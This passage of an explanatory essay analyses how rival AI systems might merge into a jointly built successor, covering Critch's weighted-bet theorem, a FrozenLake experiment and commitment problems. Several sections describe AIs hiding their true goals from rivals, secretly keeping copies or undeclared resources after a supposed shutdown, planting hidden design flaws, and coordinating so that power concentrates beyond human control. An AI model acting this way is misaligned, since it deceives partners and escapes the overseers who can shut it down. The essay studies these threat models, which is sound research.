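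Dai replied that the parties should agree on a way to find out each side's real values, perhaps from records of how each AI was trained, rather than base the merger on the values an AI reports or even those it has at the time. Dai also thought that a superintelligent AI could probably guess its rival's real values quite well from its historical knowledge and from simulations.

Ngo doubted this, because a more intelligent rival is better at both deceiving and detecting deception. Looking at how the rival behaved when it was less capable may not help, since it is hard to tell whether an AI has really changed or has become better at hiding its goals. Ngo added that if AIs could discover each other's real values in this way, they wouldn't need to watch each other build the successor.

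Dai also suggested that AIs might learn to reveal their own workings in a way that others can verify, if the other side does the same. Dai compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of geese set off a radar warning, the spies could report that no attack was under way. But this would reveal only an AI's present values, which it may have changed to prepare for the negotiation. To rule that out, the parties would need trustworthy records from before either expected to negotiate, and it isn't clear that rival AIs would have any.

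### Different priors or unshared evidence

So far, Alice and Bob have disagreed because their priors differ. Suppose instead that they start with the same prior, which gives red and green an equal chance. Each then privately runs a test that predicts the tint correctly nine times out of ten. Alice's test indicates red and Bob's indicates green. Alice now gives red a 90% chance and Bob gives it 10%, as in the original story, and each expects 27 from the bet.

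This time they should not bet. If they combine the two results, the tests cancel out, both go back to 50%, and each would rather split the cake. They don't have to show each other the results. If Alice knows that Bob started at 50% and hears that he is now at 10%, she can infer his test result.

This is why Critch's theorem assumes that the parties have finished learning from each other and that their beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo make the same assumption and note that, by Aumann's theorem, any disagreement left at that point must come from different priors. The parties could test for such disagreement by sharing what they know and revising their opinions, then bet only on whatever disagreement remains.

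A party may prefer to pass off its evidence as part of its prior. Suppose that Alice's 90% really is her prior, while Bob began at 50% and moved to 10% after his test. If he shows Alice the result, she moves from 90% to 50%. With equal starting weights, the robot then gives her the cake on red and splits it on green, which is worth 25 to her and 18 to him. If he hides the test and says that he always expected green, the robot makes the original bet, from which Bob expects 27. Alice also expects 27, but she would value the bet at only 15 if she knew the test result.

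Trading starting weight for information, as Critch suggests, can't help Alice here. Bob would want a deal worth at least 27 to him, and every such deal is worth at most 15 to a well-informed Alice, which is no better than the bet he offers anyway. The trade can work if the information improves the successor's plans as well as settling who wins a bet. If B had an old survey showing a much cheaper route for the pipeline, A could give up some weight for it and still get a bigger array. But A would have to judge the survey's value before reading it, because afterward A would have no reason to give up any weight.

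Critch also sketches a way for the parties to settle their beliefs before they bargain. Each would state what it would believe in response to every opinion the other might hold, and they would look for a pair of opinions that neither would revise after learning the other's. There may be several such pairs, and since each could lead to a different deal, the parties would have to bargain over which one to use.

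## Whether the losing party can be held to the deal

The parties agree on the weights before they know how things will turn out, so one of them may later be getting less from the merger than it could get by leaving. This risk is greatest when the weights shift with the evidence, because such a deal consists largely of bets, and one party loses each bet.

### Before and after the evidence

Alice is 90% sure the cake's tint is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each values their bet on the tint at 27, compared with 20 for an even split. These judgements are *ex ante*, which Desai and colleagues define as made before the robot has done anything. If the tint turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, and he would cancel the deal and insist on half the cake if he could.

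Beforehand, Bob was weighing a likely gain against an unlikely loss, and now he faces only the loss. His values haven't changed, and he hasn't found a mistake in his reasoning. The AIs with the safe could end up in the same position. Each expected to have about 88% of the weight once the successor had tried the lock, but if A's guess works, B has only 5%.

Bob nevertheless has a reason to commit himself in advance. If he could insist on a split after red while Alice had to honour the bet after green, she would expect 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18. She would do better with an even split from the start, so she would refuse the bet. Bob can have a bet worth 27 only if Alice believes that he will honour it when he loses.

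### An experiment on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues worried that losing parties "may be tempted to end cooperation", and built a small simulation to see how a loser's expectations change as the successor acts.

Desai and colleagues adapted FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid by moving north, south, east or west. In one version, every move succeeds. In the other, a move fails 20% of the time and the agent slides onto a neighbouring square it wasn't aiming for. They gave the grid two goals. Party 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and is certain that moves always succeed. Party 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that moves fail 20% of the time.

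The agent's best move depends on where it is and how much weight each party currently has. The weights can take infinitely many values, so the researchers used an approximate method called point-based value iteration. They computed plans for 331 sample points, and the agent used those plans for the weights in between.

The agent first ran in the world where moves never fail. It set off towards goal 2, in the top right corner. Party 1 gave each successful move a probability of 100% and party 2 gave it 80%, so each success cut party 2's weight by a fifth relative to party 1's. After eight successes in a row, party 2's relative weight had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value. At frame 9 the agent turned downwards and headed for goal 1.

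Next, an agent with the same policy ran in the slippery world, where its first move failed. Party 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and the agent headed for goal 2.

The researchers then estimated what the losing party would have expected at each point. From each situation the agent had passed through, they ran 100 simulations in a world that worked as the loser believed, and averaged the rewards. In the first run, party 2 saw a high chance of reaching its goal until frame 9, when its estimate began to fall sharply. In the second, party 1 no longer expected to reach its goal after the first slip.

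Party 2 stayed confident while its weight shrank with every move, probably because it kept expecting a slip, which would have given it all the weight for good. It put the chance of at least one slip in the next five moves at 67%. A party like this sees little reason to leave until the successor has already turned towards the other side's goal, and by then it may be too late.

The experiment confirms that the rule settles bets as the theorem predicts, and shows how suddenly a loser's prospects can collapse. But we can't tell from it whether a real party would withdraw, because the two parties here are fixed models of the ice. They don't bargain over the starting weights, have no outside option, and can't leave. They also don't learn, so party 2's estimate of the chance of a slip is still 20% after eight perfect moves, and party 1's is still zero after a slip.

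### Deals that survive the chance to leave

Economists who study marriage have a similar problem, since either spouse can usually leave. *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (2026) compares three assumptions about the weights a couple gives to each spouse's interests. Under full commitment, the weights never change. Under limited commitment, they change only when one spouse would be better off outside the household. Under no commitment, they vary over time.

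Suppose the cake's owners have limited commitment, so either can walk away with something worth 5 after seeing the tint. To keep Bob after red, the robot has to offer him at least 5. The most efficient way is a lottery in which it gives Alice the whole cake 75% of the time and splits it 25% of the time. Bob has to decide whether to stay before the robot runs the lottery. After green, the robot does the same for Alice.

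| Deal | Worth to each beforehand | Worth to the winner after the tint | Worth to the loser after the tint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full bet | 27 | 30 | 0 |
| Bet that either can leave | 25.25 | 27.5 | 5 |
| Even split | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With equal starting weights, the red tint raises Alice's share of the weight to 90%. The robot then has to cut that share to two-thirds, where it is indifferent between giving her the whole cake and splitting the cake evenly. If walking away were worth 20 to the loser, an even split would be the only possible outcome, so there would be no bet to make.

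In the marriage model, the weights change only when someone would otherwise leave. In Critch's successor, they change even when everyone keeps to the deal, because the deal requires it. Alice's weight rises from 50% to 90% because she won the bet, while the cut in her weight to two-thirds is a concession to keep Bob.

Bob can't get that concession just by asking for it, because after red, every plan that is better for him is worse for Alice. The same is true of Critch's successor in general. At every step it maximises a weighted total of what the parties expect at that moment, so as long as both still have some weight, no change of plan would benefit both. The deal is therefore in danger only if one party can leave or credibly threaten to.

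### Building the successor together

AIs might be able to make leaving the deal impossible. Tim Freeman, who took part in the early mailing-list discussions, suggested a way for one AI to prove to another what code it runs. The first AI builds a new copy of itself from scratch while the other watches, then hands its resources to the copy and shuts down. Dai pointed out that two AIs could merge by the same method, and called the technology secure joint construction. They would bargain until they agreed on a program, build a machine to run it while checking each other's work, then hand the machine everything they owned and shut down.

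In Dai's first message about mergers, watching the construction was a way to check the successor's goals. The shutdown also enforces the deal, because once both parties are gone, neither can withdraw, however badly the evidence turns out for one of them.

Dai proposed programming the successor so that neither AI loses anything by handing over its resources first, even if the other cheats. If only A hands over its resources, the successor acts exactly as A would have acted on its own, and if only B does, it acts as B would have. It carries out the joint plan only if both hand over their resources.

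Dai tested this reasoning on the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each AI gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The AIs submit the same program, which cooperates if both have transferred their resources and defects otherwise. If A keeps its resources, the machine playing B's part defects, so A gets at most 1. If A transfers them, it gets 3.

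Freeman's method was meant to let AIs read each other's source code, and Dai conjectured that merging allows exactly the same agreements as reading code. Readers proved this for simple games. With either technology and random draws that both can rely on, two players can hold each other to any outcome that gives each at least its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Very lopsided deals meet this condition, as do bets that ruin the loser.

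Merging may be simpler in practice than cooperation between programs that read each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the early proposals for such cooperation as brittle because they depended on an exact match. Two programs that behaved identically but differed by one comma would not cooperate. AIs that merge by building one machine need only a single program, so they avoid this problem.

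Dai's paperclip and staple AIs could toss a coin to choose their successor's goal, but both would still have to hand over their resources first. If they tossed the coin before that, the loser would have no reason to go through with the merger, because it would be giving everything it owns to a machine that makes only the other's product. After the handover, the successor would have to use a coin that neither of them can rig.

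### What the parties could still hide

All this assumes that each AI understands the machine it is watching. Ngo objected to Dai that it won't if the machine is a neural network that nobody can interpret. The observer could confirm that every number was copied correctly without learning what the network will try to do. Protected chips could help a little by issuing a fingerprint of the network they are running, much as a phone can be identified by a key that its main system can't read. The fingerprint would show that the chips are running the agreed network, but not whether that network has the goals the parties intended. The parties would also have to trust whoever made the chips.

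Shutting down an AI also doesn't prove that it is gone, because software is easy to copy. B could leave a copy of itself on a distant computer with some resources that A doesn't know about. Dai's program responds only when the successor can detect that a party has failed to hand over resources. One participant in the discussions suggested handing them over gradually, so that a cheat could gain only a little at each step. But some assets can't be divided, and this method still doesn't reveal resources that a party never declared. The temptation to keep a hidden reserve is strongest when the deal contains large bets, because the reserve is worth most to a party that has just lost a bet.

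Unequal power causes a different problem. Suppose both AIs know that A would win a war with 90% probability, and that the war would cost each of them a trillion dollars. Both would do better if B gave A 90% of what they were fighting over, but A could then use its new strength to take the rest. A merger avoids this because A has to give up its resources too. B still has to survive the construction of the successor, though, and a much cleverer A might hide a flaw in the design that B couldn't find. B can protect itself by watching the construction only if it is competent enough to understand what it sees.

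A stronger party, A, could also claim that a secret weapon entitles it to more weight but refuse to show the weapon to the other party, B, because doing so would lose the advantage. One suggestion is that B first build a machine, under A's supervision, that must give A a larger share if an inspection confirms the weapon. Critics replied that A reveals something just by mentioning the weapon. They added that an inspector both sides could trust would have to control all the relevant resources, so the AIs would practically need to merge before they could start to bargain.

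Finally, the parties may not be able to shut themselves down. Alice and Bob are people, and so are the citizens of the two countries that Desai and colleagues had in mind. If Bob can switch the robot off after a red tint, he can threaten to do so to reopen the deal. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai was thinking of humans who can shut down an AI and its successors. That power makes the AI safer for its owner but also less reliable as a partner.

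### Whether today's AIs can merge

One critic on LessWrong argued that current AIs can't merge, and that their ability to coordinate will improve gradually. Power would then concentrate slowly enough for people to notice the harm and pull back. The critic expected humans to hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than we do, which would leave the problem of perfectly coordinated AIs to our smarter descendants.

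The other side replied that engineers already routinely merge models by averaging their internal numbers, and could also combine two models by training a new one with the pooled computing power, algorithms and data of both. The critic answered that "merging" had meant forming one agent that pursues both sets of values, and doubted that averaging does this reliably. The other side then asked why the limits of current models should be much evidence about later ones, and whether any solution would still be available once AIs were in charge.

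The critic is right about averaging. Training a new model from pooled resources is closer to what Dai described, but no one can yet confirm that a trained network pursues an agreed mix of goals, so neither party could safely shut down afterwards. The argument from gradual progress is weaker, because if the main obstacle is that no one can check a network's goals, merging could become possible soon after someone finds a way to do so.

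For now, researchers are working on looser commitments between AI agents that stay separate. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops ways for language-model agents to negotiate contracts and tests how the contracts change their behaviour. It warns that agents that can't commit credibly may have an incentive to deceive or manipulate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites experiments in which language models playing games sometimes behaved deceptively even when they read each other's code.

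### How much commitment each successor needs

A successor with shifting weights needs the losing party to be held to the deal more than the alternatives do, because its advantage over them comes from bets. The cake bet is worth 27 beforehand because the loser accepts 0 afterwards.

A successor with a compromise prior refuses such bets, so neither party has a lost bet to escape. But the parties may think the successor is wrong. Suppose the AIs with the safe merge because each saves 1 util in guards and lawyers, and the successor then keeps both dollars. Once they have made the saving, each would rather take its dollar back and try its own guess, which it values at 2.7 instead of 2. They would even agree to rewrite the successor to try both guesses. Both parties would never welcome the same change to Critch's successor, but a successor with a compromise prior has to be protected from its makers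 acting together as well as from each of them alone.

New evidence can make this worse. In the desert, averaging the priors with a 9% weight on A's puts the chance of groundwater just below 25%, so the successor plans a pipeline and B is content. Then a survey returns a result that is twice as likely if there is groundwater. The successor's estimate rises to 40% and it switches to wells. B's own estimate rises only from 20% to 33%, so B expects 0.27 from the wells and would rather fight, which it expects to yield 0.3. A successor with shifting weights doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. If the starting weights are equal and the survey is right two times in three, it also digs wells, even though it uses B's own estimate to judge B's interests.

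A successor with incomplete preferences can need less commitment if it departs from a default only when both parties want it to, and if the default is what they would get by leaving. Neither party then has a reason to leave when the successor departs from the default. This protection disappears once the successor starts to bet. Both owners prefer the cake bet to an even split, but after a red tint they disagree about whether Alice should get the whole cake. If the successor consults their preferences again, it returns to the default and the bet fails. If it sticks to the plan, Bob is as tempted to leave as he was before.

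When the members of a coalition keep some power of their own, any of them can leave at any time. Without a court or other outside enforcer, they can make only deals that no member would later choose to leave. In the cake example they lose little from this restriction, because a bet that either can leave is still worth 25.25. Parties that merge but doubt they could detect a hidden copy or reserve might choose the same smaller bet. Each would give up 1.75 in expectation, but the loser would have no reason to use what it had kept back, as long as using it was worth no more than 5.
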